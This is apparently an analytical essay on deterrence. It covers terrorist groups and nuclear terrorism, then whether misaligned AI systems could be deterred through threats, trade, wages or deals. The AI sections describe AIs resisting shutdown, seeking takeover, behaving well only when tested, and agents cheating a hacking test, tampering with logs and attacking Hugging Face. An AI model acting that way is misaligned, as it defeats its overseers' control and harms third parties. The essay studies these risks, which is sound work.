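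In 2014 the Islamic State declared a caliphate across much of Iraq and Syria, where it collected taxes, ran courts and sold oil. When Syrian rebels backed by Turkey advanced on Dabiq in October 2016, most of its fighters withdrew, and its propagandists explained that this was not the prophesied battle. The leaders treated the prophecy as flexible when following it would have meant losing an army. A year later several hundred fighters left Raqqa, the group's Syrian capital, under a deal with the forces besieging them.

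| | Aum Shinrikyo, 1990–95 | Al-Qaeda | Islamic State |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consistent preferences | Mostly | Yes | Yes |
| Something to threaten | Leaders' freedom, communes | Leaders' lives, bases, political cause | Territory, income, leaders' lives |
| Limited aims | No | Partly | No, though it put some off |
| Accurate perception | Very poor | Poor about American resolve | Poor about foreign armies |
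| Control over members | Strong | Strong at the centre, weak among affiliates | Strong in its territory, weak over followers abroad |

The Islamic State had more to lose than al-Qaeda, but governments rarely managed to use this to deter it, partly because its enemies had already decided to destroy it and it gained little by holding back. It murdered American hostages after American air strikes began, and it organised the attacks in Paris in November 2015, soon after France started bombing its positions in Syria. Its relations with Israel were calmer. Moshe Ya'alon, a former Israeli defence minister, said in 2017 that its local allies near the Golan Heights had once apologised after firing at Israeli troops.

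### Partial deterrence

Critics usually give three reasons why terrorists can't be deterred: they are irrational, they are too highly motivated to fear punishment, and nobody can find them to retaliate. Trager and Zagorcheva (2005), in *Deterring Terrorism*, think the second objection is the most serious but holds for only a few groups. They define a group's motivation as how much it values its political goals relative to everything else, such as life, freedom and property. They argue that even highly motivated people will avoid an action that threatens their political goals.

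The Philippine and American governments, for example, accommodated some local aims of the Moro Islamic Liberation Front, a separatist group in the southern Philippines, and could withdraw this accommodation if the group helped al-Qaeda. Trager and Zagorcheva thought this would keep the separatists apart from more dangerous groups, and that attacking both would have driven them together. Later events support this view, since the separatists signed a peace agreement in 2014 and went on to lead the region's autonomous government.

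An opponent that will not give up violence may also accept limits on it. In 1996 Israel bombed southern Lebanon heavily to stop attacks by Hezbollah, and about 400,000 Lebanese fled north. Hezbollah kept firing rockets throughout. In the agreement that ended the campaign, Hezbollah promised not to attack targets inside Israel, and Israel promised not to attack Lebanese civilians. Hezbollah went on fighting Israeli troops in Lebanon, but the limits held, more or less, until the war of 2006.

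Trager and Zagorcheva also point out that a large attack needs financiers, suppliers and recruiters, many of them less committed than the attackers. They recommend threatening these people early, when success is still unlikely. Suppose a financier values a successful attack at 100 and being arrested at −50. At the outset, with a 5% chance of success, the plan has an expected value of 5 to him, so a 15% chance of arrest, with an expected value of −7.5, is enough to stop him. Just before the attack, with an 80% chance of success, the plan's expected value is 80, and even certain arrest would not stop him.

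These arguments are much weaker against a group that wants destruction for its own sake. A financier who valued success at 10,000 would go ahead even at the outset, because a 5% chance would be worth 500 to him. Threats against a group's political cause can work only if the group has a cause that its enemies could tolerate. Trager and Zagorcheva accept that nobody can deter highly motivated terrorists whose preferences are exactly opposed to the state's, though they thought that only parts of al-Qaeda fitted this description from an American point of view. They warn that such a group may keep quiet only to build up for a larger attack.

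Deterrence theorists would still expect apocalyptic groups to respond to deterrence by denial, because guarded targets make success less likely. That is reasonable for groups that are selective about their targets, but if a group regards all outsiders as enemies, guarding an embassy just makes an unguarded train a more attractive target.

Threats against a group's early crimes work only if the police are likely to discover those crimes. In 1988, when Asahara still hoped to save the world peacefully, Aum hid a death, partly for fear of losing its legal standing. It then killed a witness to protect the secret. Japan's police were cautious about investigating religious organisations until 1995, so Aum had good reason to think it could hide its crimes.

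### Whether a state would hand over a bomb

No terrorist group has built a nuclear weapon, and a group that wanted to use one would probably need a government's help. George W. Bush feared that a dictator might provide it secretly. Lieber and Press (2013), in *Why States Won't Give Nuclear Weapons to Terrorists*, replied that the dictator could not expect to stay anonymous. They found that investigators had identified the group responsible for 97% of attacks that killed ten or more people in the United States or on the territory of a major American ally. Few countries sponsor terrorism, and few groups have more than one or two sponsors, so once investigators had identified the group, they would have few governments to suspect.

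The argument holds even if the success rate is much lower than 97%. With the baseline figures from the first section, any chance of retaliation above 1% is enough. If the victim traced only one bomb in ten to its source and retaliated in only half of those cases, the chance would still be 5%. The Belfer Center policy brief *States Will Not Give Nuclear Weapons to Terrorists* argues that a leader who did not care about retaliation would probably launch a nuclear strike directly instead of using terrorists.

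This argument is persuasive about governments that decide to hand over a weapon, but it applies less well to weapons or material that leave a country without permission. In a generally favourable review, Leah (2013), in *Article Review 25*, notes that the supplier might be an individual such as A. Q. Khan, the Pakistani scientist whose network sold nuclear technology abroad. Levi, in *Deterring State Sponsorship of Nuclear Terrorism*, treats theft as a separate problem, since a government needs encouragement to guard its material as well as threats against giving it away. A threat to punish a government for carelessness might also discourage it from reporting a theft quickly, when the report would be most useful.

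The list of suspects has also grown since 2013, when Lieber and Press could say that Pakistan was the only sponsor of terrorism with nuclear weapons or enough material to make them. Iran now has a stock of highly enriched uranium that inspectors cannot see. Two suspects are still few enough for their argument to work, but a government that expects its enemies to destroy it might care less about being a suspect.

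Leah also asks whether terrorists would want to carry out a nuclear attack if it meant losing their sponsors. The Taliban, al-Qaeda's hosts in Afghanistan, lost power within three months of the 2001 attacks, and al-Qaeda lost its main base. That should discourage an organisation with a long-term political programme, but not one that expected the world to end. But an apocalyptic group would still have to get the weapon from a government that expected to survive. Lieber and Press's argument therefore applies better to such groups than Trager and Zagorcheva's, because it does not depend on what the group wants.

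The argument depends on the group needing a sponsor, but Aum made its own sarin. Attribution was also slow after the Matsumoto attack. Police took almost nine months to move against Aum, which by then had attacked Tokyo. Matsumoto killed seven people at the time and an eighth years later, which puts it below Lieber and Press's threshold of ten deaths.

### The apocalyptic residual

The philosopher Nick Bostrom asks in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019) what would have happened if anyone could have made a nuclear bomb out of glass, metal and a battery. He thinks many cities would not have survived, because somebody would have used the bombs out of hatred, revenge, delusion or curiosity, however harsh the punishment. He calls the actors who would destroy civilisation "even at high cost to themselves" the "apocalyptic residual".

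Deterrence can reduce the number of people who would commit such an act, but by definition it does not work on those who remain willing. Whether that matters depends on how many people have the means. If N people have the means and each has a probability f of being willing despite deterrence, the chance that at least one of them is willing is 1 − (1 − f)^N. Bostrom thinks it plausible that f is more than one in a million. The table uses one in a million and then half that.

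| People with the means | Chance that at least one is willing, if f is 1 in a million | The same, if f is 1 in 2 million |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.01% | 0.005% |
| 10,000 | 1% | 0.5% |
| 1 million | 63% | 39% |
| 10 million | More than 99.9% | 99.3% |

While only a hundred people have the means to attack, the residual of people willing to do so hardly matters. Once ten million have the means, an attack is almost certain, even if the number of willing people is halved. If one person in a million is willing, there are about 8,000 such people among 8 billion, and halving the rate leaves about 4,000. Bostrom estimates that halving the residual might reduce the risk from such technologies by only 5% or 10%, because nobody knows whether it would take one attacker or thousands to devastate civilisation.

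The calculation assumes that the people with the means are a random sample of humanity. Early on, however, they would be specialists, and Bostrom accepts that screening them could help for a few years. The calculation also assumes that being willing is enough to succeed. Aum had money, trained scientists and years of near-immunity from the police, yet most of its attacks failed. If success takes a team, one willing person in a million is much less dangerous, because willing people first have to find each other without attracting attention.

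Bostrom's answer to a technology that really was easy to use is policing thorough enough to stop anyone from preparing an attack. In one version, everyone would wear cameras and microphones, which he calculates would cost $140 a person each year, less than 1% of the world's income. Hanson (2018), in *Vulnerable world hypothesis*, doubts that technology is making the world more vulnerable in this way and worries about relying too much on governance. A state with such powers would also be a danger to its own citizens. Bostrom says that the possible harms would have to be weighed, but he discusses them little.

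### How many such people there are

Bostrom's figure of one in a million is a guess, and there is little evidence to test it, but Aum allows a rough check. Japanese prosecutors indicted 192 people, about 1.5 per million of Japan's population. But many of them had committed lesser crimes, and few seem likely to have joined in mass murder without Asahara. If Aum was the only group of its kind in the world at that time, those 192 people were about one in 30 million of the world's population. Even at that rate, if everyone alive now had access to a weapon, about 270 of the 8 billion would be willing to use it.

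Airline pilots provide another comparison, since each of them could kill a planeload of people. In 2015 a Germanwings co-pilot deliberately flew his plane into a mountain, killing all 150 people on board. Such cases are very rare among several hundred thousand pilots. Airlines screen their pilots, so the rate in the general population may be higher. But someone who would kill a planeload of strangers in a suicide might not want to kill millions.

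In July 1995 the US State Department's counterterrorism coordinator predicted that chemical and biological attacks would probably happen again and again. The Islamic State later used chemical weapons on battlefields in Iraq and Syria, but no group has since carried out an attack like the one on the Tokyo subway. Either very few people want to carry out such an attack, or very few of those who want to can. The record so far fits both explanations, but only the first would be reassuring if the means became easy to get.

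## Whether AI systems could be deterred

Aum Shinrikyo's leaders tried to stay out of prison, and the Islamic State gave up a prophesied battlefield to save its fighters. Even these groups consisted of people, and most people mind dying or losing their freedom, but an AI system might not. Researchers worry most about misaligned AI systems, which pursue goals their developers did not intend. If such a system became able to resist human control, people would want to know which threats could deter it.

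### Intelligence without familiar goals

Bostrom's *The Superintelligent Will* (2012) defends the orthogonality thesis, which bears on whether AI systems could be deterred. The thesis holds that more or less any level of intelligence can go with more or less any final goal, meaning something an agent wants for its own sake. For example, a very intelligent system could care only about counting the grains of sand on one island.

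Bostrom uses "intelligence" to mean skill at predicting, planning and finding means to ends, which is close to instrumental rationality. People who think some goals are irrational can therefore accept the thesis. Derek Parfit imagined a man who cares about all his future pain except pain on future Tuesdays. Parfit thought this indifference irrational, but Bostrom points out that such a man could still plan well. Felix Oppenheim also separated intelligence from goals, arguing that Satan could be highly intelligent.

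The thesis concerns what is possible, and it does not imply that companies, which train their systems to follow instructions and be helpful, are likely to build one that counts sand. But it does give reason to doubt that a system would come to fear death or care about people just by being clever enough.

The instrumental convergence thesis is that some intermediate aims are useful for almost any final goal, so most intelligent agents will pursue them. Bostrom's examples include staying in operation, keeping one's goals unchanged and acquiring resources. A system can usually do more to achieve a future goal if it is still running, so it has a reason to avoid shutdown even if it places no value on its own existence.

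This gives an AI something to lose, as deterrence requires, but also reasons to take resources from people and stop them from interfering. The table applies the five assumptions of deterrence theory to an AI with goals of its own.

| Assumption | How an AI might differ from a state |
|---|---|
| Consistent preferences | Training may leave one model with different goals in different settings |
| Something to threaten | It may value staying in operation only as a means |
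| Limited aims | More resources may always serve its goal better |
| Accurate perception | It may reason well, but people control much of what it sees and remembers |
| Control over its own forces | It may run as thousands of copies, which may or may not act together |

### What a threat of deletion is worth

A person who dies loses almost everything they care about, but if an AI wants to survive only in order to achieve a goal, its deletion matters to it only as much as its absence would set back that goal.

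Suppose that an AI values achieving its goal at 1,000, and that its chance of success is 50% if it keeps running and 10% if humans delete it. It would therefore lose 400 in expected value if deleted. A second AI has the same goal and the same 50% chance, but copies of it would carry on the work, so deletion would lower its chance only to 49% and it would lose 10. If misbehaving would gain each AI 50, the first would hold back whenever it thought misbehaving was more than 12.5% likely to get it deleted, while the second would misbehave even if deletion were certain.

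Human rulers can seldom rely on others to finish their work after they die, but software could normally rely on its copies to do so. Bostrom notes that a system able to copy itself may care little about any particular copy, and may care more about keeping its goal intact than about surviving. A threat to retrain every copy to pursue a different goal could therefore deter an AI that would not be deterred by a threat to delete one copy.

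A threat also fails to deter an agent whose goals end before the punishment would come. An agent that wants only to finish a task by this evening loses nothing if humans shut it down tomorrow.

People could try to deter an AI by threatening its goal, as Beres and Chain suggested doing with a leadership that ranks something above its country's survival. But people would first have to know what the goal was. A misaligned AI has a goal that its developers did not intend, and it may have good reason to hide that goal.

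### A safe share or a gamble

Suppose an AI can safely keep 0.1% of the world's resources, or try to seize all of them with a 1% chance of success. If it fails, it loses everything. Its choice depends on how it values resources. In the table, having all of them is worth 1.

| How the AI values resources | Value of a safe 0.1% | Value of a 1% chance of everything | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| In proportion to the amount | 0.001 | 0.01 | Gambles |
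| By the square root of the amount | 0.032 | 0.01 | Keeps its share |
| 0.1% satisfies it fully | 1 | 0.01 | Keeps its share |

All three AIs face the same punishment and understand the odds equally well. To deter the first, humans would have to reduce its chance of success below 0.1% or let it keep more than 1% of everything. The second would keep its share at the current odds but would gamble if its chance of success rose to 5%. The third would keep its share unless success were certain.

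However, a system with a modest goal will not necessarily behave modestly. Bostrom imagines a system that wants exactly 32 paperclips. Once it had made them, it could keep acquiring resources to check repeatedly that it had counted correctly. It would stop only if continuing had some downside. Suppose it is 99.9% sure it has succeeded and controlling the world would make it 99.99% sure. The improvement is so small that a 0.1% chance of losing the paperclips in the attempt would be enough to stop it. Such a system would be easy to deter, but dangerous if nobody could threaten it.

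### Why humans and AIs might fight anyway

Humans and AIs might go to war even if both calculated well. In *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, Simon Goldstein, a philosopher at the University of Hong Kong, examines this possibility using Fearon's bargaining model. He assumes that the AIs are roughly as powerful as humans and have goals that conflict with human goals.

In the model, two sides dispute a pot of resources, and a war would destroy part of it. If war would destroy 20% and each side has an even chance of winning, fighting is worth 0.5 × 0.8 = 40% of the pot to each. Both would therefore prefer any split that gives each more than 40%. Since peace always leaves more to share, rational opponents will fight only if something prevents a deal.

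Humans and AIs might disagree about who would win a war. If each side thinks it has a 70% chance, each expects fighting to yield 56% of what is at stake after the losses from war, and no split can give both that much. Goldstein considers this kind of disagreement especially likely. Tests of AI ability are a poor guide to military strength, nobody has fought such a war before, and humans may assume that software could never beat them. Each side would also have reasons to bluff.

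The balance of power might also be changing. AI systems have improved, sometimes suddenly, as developers have used more data and computing power, and they may increasingly improve themselves. Suppose there is one pot now and another later, the winner of a war now takes both, and war destroys a fifth of whatever is at stake. Suppose also that humans have a 90% chance of winning now but only a 20% chance later.

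- If humans fight now, they can expect 0.9 × 0.8 × 2 = 1.44 pots.
- If they wait, the AIs could expect 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64 of the second pot by fighting for it, so they would accept no less. Humans would keep at most 0.36 of it. Even if the AIs handed over the whole first pot, humans would end up with only 1.36.

Humans would do better to attack at once than to wait until the AIs were stronger. Israel had a similar motive when it bombed Iraq's reactor in 1981. AIs that foresaw such an attack would have a reason to strike first. Promising to be generous later would not help, because nothing would bind the AIs to that promise once they were stronger.

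Goldstein's last concern is that such a war would be hard to limit. Schelling thought enemies keep wars small by stopping at obvious boundaries, such as a coastline or the line between conventional and nuclear weapons. Each side respects the boundary because the other could cross it too. AIs might have no cities or civilians for humans to spare in return, and the computers that run them might be in human cities.

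Goldstein suggests measuring AI abilities better, capping their growth, and perhaps giving AIs their own territory, such as Antarctica. A territory would give humans something to threaten, but it would also give the AIs a base outside human control. A cap on growth seems the most useful because it would remove the reason to attack early. However, competing companies and governments would all have to comply with it.

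Goldstein introduced the paper on the forum LessWrong in a post titled *Will AI and humanity go to war?* One reader objected that nobody can negotiate with a hurricane, and that ants have little to gain from working out how to bargain with humans. Goldstein accepts this for AIs far stronger than humans, so he limits his argument to the period in which an AI could do great harm but might still lose.

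### Trade instead of punishment

Peter Salib, a law professor at the University of Houston, and Goldstein argue in *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2026) that threats of legal punishment would probably add little even in that period. AI systems are now their makers' property, and a company that found a system pursuing the wrong goals would shut it down or retrain it, with the backing of the police and courts. A capable system would know this, so further penalties would not deter it: "AIs cannot be made worse off than they already expect to be." In the attack condition, S has collapsed, as it had for Castro in October 1962 and for Aum once it expected the police.

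They represent the position as a prisoner's dilemma, with the AIs' payoff first. A human attack here includes shutting down or retraining the AIs.

| | Humans attack | Humans leave AIs alone |
|---|---|---|
| AIs attack | 1,000, 1,000 | 5,000, 0 |
| AIs leave humans alone | 0, 5,000 | 3,000, 3,000 |

Whatever the other side does, each side does better by attacking, so both attack and get 1,000 instead of 3,000.

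Salib and Goldstein doubt that giving AIs a right not to be deleted would solve the problem, because humans would lose something every time they honoured it and AIs would expect them to break the promise. The right would also fail under slightly different payoffs. If a successful attack brought 3,999 instead of 5,000, any concession large enough to make AIs obey would leave humans no better off than leaving them alone.

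"AI Rights for Human Safety" proposes that AIs should be able to make contracts, own property and sue. An AI might design a vaccine in exchange for computing time to use as it liked. Courts could enforce small bargains like this one, though they could never enforce a promise not to overthrow humanity. If each exchange is worth 3 to each side, 1,667 exchanges are worth 5,001 to each, which is more than either could gain by attacking. Peace is then the best choice for a side that expects the other to keep the peace, but a side that expects an attack still does better by attacking first.

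The argument gives AIs a reason to want humans alive, which a threat of deletion does not, but it depends on both sides caring about a distant future. Salib and Goldstein leave out discounting, the tendency to value later gains less, and say that including it would usually only require more exchanges. With a constant gain of 3, this is true only if the discount is tiny. If each exchange carries more than a 0.06% chance that the arrangement will collapse before the next one, even an endless series is worth less than 5,000. At one exchange a day, that is about a 20% chance of collapse each year. A world of rapidly improving AI could easily be less stable than that, and the series would then be worth less than 5,000 unless the gains from trade also grew.

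AIs could also use their earnings to become strong enough to do without trade. Because of this risk, Salib and Goldstein would make AIs' rights conditional on their not building up the power to harm people. They also think that even a much stronger AI might hire humans for less valuable work, to save its own time for other things. This arrangement would fail if humans and AIs competed for something both needed, such as energy. If humans foresaw this, they would have the same reason to attack early as in Goldstein's model of shifting power.

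### Paying an AI to hold back

Humans could also pay an AI a wage, which it would lose if it rebelled and failed. In Forethought's *Risk-Averse AIs* (2026), the philosophers Elliott Thornley and William MacAskill propose that companies pay their AIs and, after some checks, let them spend the money on whatever they value.

The price depends on the AI's attitude to risk. An AI that valued resources in proportion, and thought it had an even chance of seizing the universe, would turn down any offer of less than half the universe. Thornley and MacAskill therefore suggest training AIs to be risk-averse, so that each extra dollar matters less than the one before. As an example they use the formula

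u(w) = 1 − e^(−0.01w)

where w is the AI's wealth in dollars and u is how much it values that wealth. However rich the AI becomes, u never rises above 1, so an even chance of owning everything is worth 0.5. Suppose the AI thinks that humans are only 51% likely to keep their promise to pay. An offer of $394 is then worth 0.51 × 0.9806, or just over 0.5, and the AI accepts it. Spread over time, with the AI discounting the future at 10% a year, this comes to about 10 cents a day.

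If the AI thought humans were 90% likely to pay, about $81 would be enough to keep it from rebelling. If it put the chance at 50% or less, no sum would be enough, because even a promise of the whole universe would be worth no more to it than rebelling. Like Kennedy's promise not to invade Cuba, the offer is useful only if the other side believes it.

Thornley and MacAskill admit that preferring a 51% chance of $394 to a 50% chance of everything seems unwise. But the preference is consistent, and they see no reason why an AI that reflected on it would give it up. An economist would call this AI rational, though its preferences are extreme in a way that makes it easy to deter.

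Nobody yet knows how to produce such preferences reliably. Zhang, Okoroafor and colleagues (2026), in *Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Risk Aversion in Language Models*, trained small language models to choose cautiously in low-stakes gambles and then offered them astronomically large ones. Training raised the rate at which one model picked the safe option, "Cooperate", from 2% to between 39% and about 70%, depending on the method. This is a large change, but a system that holds back 70% of the time has less than a 3% chance of holding back on ten independent occasions in a row. The researchers agree that the method is not yet reliable enough to be a failsafe.

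Training may also need to use gambles with real stakes. *Can risk aversion learned at low stakes generalize*, a LessWrong post on this research, warns that future AIs may be hard to fool, so training them on imaginary money might not change how they treat real resources.

Strong risk aversion can also make an AI dangerous. Thornley and MacAskill describe an AI that cares only about human welfare and is strongly averse to the worst outcomes. It might refuse a useful instruction because of a tiny risk, or even try to drive humanity extinct to prevent an even worse fate. They advise companies not to give an AI both strong risk aversion and the goal of maximising welfare.

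Redwood Research's *Making deals with early schemers* focuses on misaligned AIs that are too weak to have much chance of taking over. Such an AI can expect its developer to replace it with a stronger model, which may well have different goals, so it gains little by waiting. Redwood, which researches how to control untrustworthy AI, proposes that companies donate money to a foundation that would represent the AI's interests. In return, the AI would reveal that it was misaligned, point out security flaws and stop sabotaging safety research. The AI would have much less reason to accept if its successor was likely to share its goals.

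The main obstacle is again the commitment problem. *Being honest with AIs* notes that people control much of what an AI perceives and remembers, so it can do little to check what they tell it. A reader's comment on *Notes on cooperating with unaligned AIs* adds that a company may not have enough power to keep a long-term promise when it falls due. *A taxonomy of barriers to trading with early misaligned AIs* suggests prioritizing deals that both sides can complete and verify soon. This is sensible, but it limits what humans can get from such deals, because they may not be able to tell good safety research from bad for years.

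Another objection is that a deal may not alarm anyone. A commenter on the LessWrong version of *Risk-Averse AIs* argued that people would take a failed takeover much more seriously than an AI's confession in a laboratory. That is probably true, but a failed takeover could kill people, and nobody could be sure in advance that it would fail.

### What current models seem to pursue

All these proposals depend on what AI systems want, which researchers have only recently begun to measure. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks, a grader scores the results, and training strengthens whatever scored well. The model may learn to do what its developers want, or it may learn to get high scores from the grader. As long as the grader rewards what the developers want, the two kinds of model behave the same way.

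Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) developed a test for reward-seeking in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*. They trained copies of the same model on invented documents. Some copies learned that the grader rewarded finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership preferred honesty, and others learned the reverse. They then gave each copy a coding task that it could finish only by breaking a promise to be honest.

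They used versions of OpenAI's o3 model from different stages of one training run, none of which had received safety training. A late version broke its promise 87% of the time when it believed the grader rewarded finishing the task, and 9% of the time when it believed the grader rewarded honesty. For an earlier version, the figures were 40% and 24%. As training went on, the model's behavior came to depend much more on what it believed the grader rewarded.

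A model like this responds strongly to incentives, which is encouraging for deterrence, but its response depends on an overseer being present. Højmark and colleagues warn that such a model may behave badly where oversight is missing or flawed, and may do well in safety tests because it recognises them as tests. In the attack condition, p would be high during testing and could fall to almost zero once the model thought nobody was checking.

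The test also does not show why a model seeks its grader's approval. If approval is the model's ultimate goal, humans can easily give or withhold it. If approval is only a means of protecting another goal, the model will stop seeking it once the grader can no longer affect that goal.

Thornley and MacAskill note that the same uncertainty may also deter an AI from trying to escape, because it cannot be sure that an apparent chance is not a test. Testing models often would strengthen this doubt, but researchers would learn less from each test, since a model might be behaving well only because it suspected it was being tested.

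Researchers have also found that some models, in some tests, act to avoid shutdown.

An incident in July 2026 is evidence of a different motive. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, while trying to cheat on ExploitGym, a test of hacking skills. The evaluation group METR investigated with Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt 2026) reports that the agents found a way to cheat on every task within four hours, then spent days trying to make the scoring program accept their cheating and tried to tamper with logs. noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident* reports that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and about 700 joined the attack.

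OpenAI first reported that the agents were trying to steal the test's solutions, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. METR concluded that they were mainly trying to learn how the scoring program worked. Either aim was narrow, yet the agents attacked another company to achieve it. An agent with limited aims can still cause harm if it puts almost no value on what it damages and expects no penalty.

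Nobody had threatened the agents with a specific punishment, so the incident does not show whether a threat would have stopped them. It is hard to think of one that would have. An agent that cares about its score on a test that will soon be over may lose nothing if its developer later deletes it. The threat most likely to work would have been to cancel the score of any agent that cheated, but the agents were trying to deceive the scorer. Stronger barriers, a form of denial, would not have depended on what the agents wanted.

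The agents also did not all act together. According to the LessWrong copy of *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, one agent judged that another's uploads were malicious and decided not to take part. Goldstein's model treats AIs as a single opponent, just as many models treat each state as a single actor. Hundreds of agents that can each decide whether to join an attack may be harder to deter than one, because a threat has to deter nearly all of them. They may also be easier to catch, because any of them could report the others.

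In *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), Kenneth Payne, who studies strategy at King's College London, had leading AI models play the heads of rival nuclear states in simulated crises. The models bluffed and tried to predict each other's moves. But their threats provoked escalation more often than compliance, and none ever chose to give way completely.

The result looks bad for deterrence, but the models were playing roles in a game and had nothing to lose if a city was destroyed. The result is therefore better evidence of how they might advise a government than of what they would do to protect their own goals. Payne has argued elsewhere that machines lack the bodily emotions that shape human judgement in war. If so, they would also lack the anger that McDermott and her colleagues think makes human threats of revenge believable. A developer could make up for this by programming a system to retaliate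 automatically, and Payne cites experiments suggesting that automated nuclear threats may be more credible because humans have less control over them.

### Deterring the governments that build AI

Deterring an AI is a different problem from deterring a government that wants to build one. Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang discuss deterring governments in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025). They expect that if one state tried to gain dominance through a much more powerful AI, its rivals would sabotage the project with cyberattacks or even by bombing data centres. They call this standoff "mutual assured AI malfunction", by analogy with mutual assured destruction.

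The opponents in this standoff are presidents and party leaders who want to stay in power and have cities and economies to lose, so they fit the rational-adversary assumption about as well as Khrushchev or Mao did. The threat also works mostly by denial, since a government has little reason to fund a project that will not survive.

Rivals would have to notice the project in time, however, and nuclear history suggests they might not. In 1964 American officials were watching the wrong Chinese site. Rivals would also have to decide how much progress was too much. A data centre used for medicine can look much like one used to train a dangerous system, and a government that expected sabotage in either case would have little reason to limit itself to medical work.

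The standoff also offers little protection once a misaligned system has escaped its makers' control. Rivals could still threaten the government that built it, but that would give the system no reason to hold back unless its goal depended on that government.
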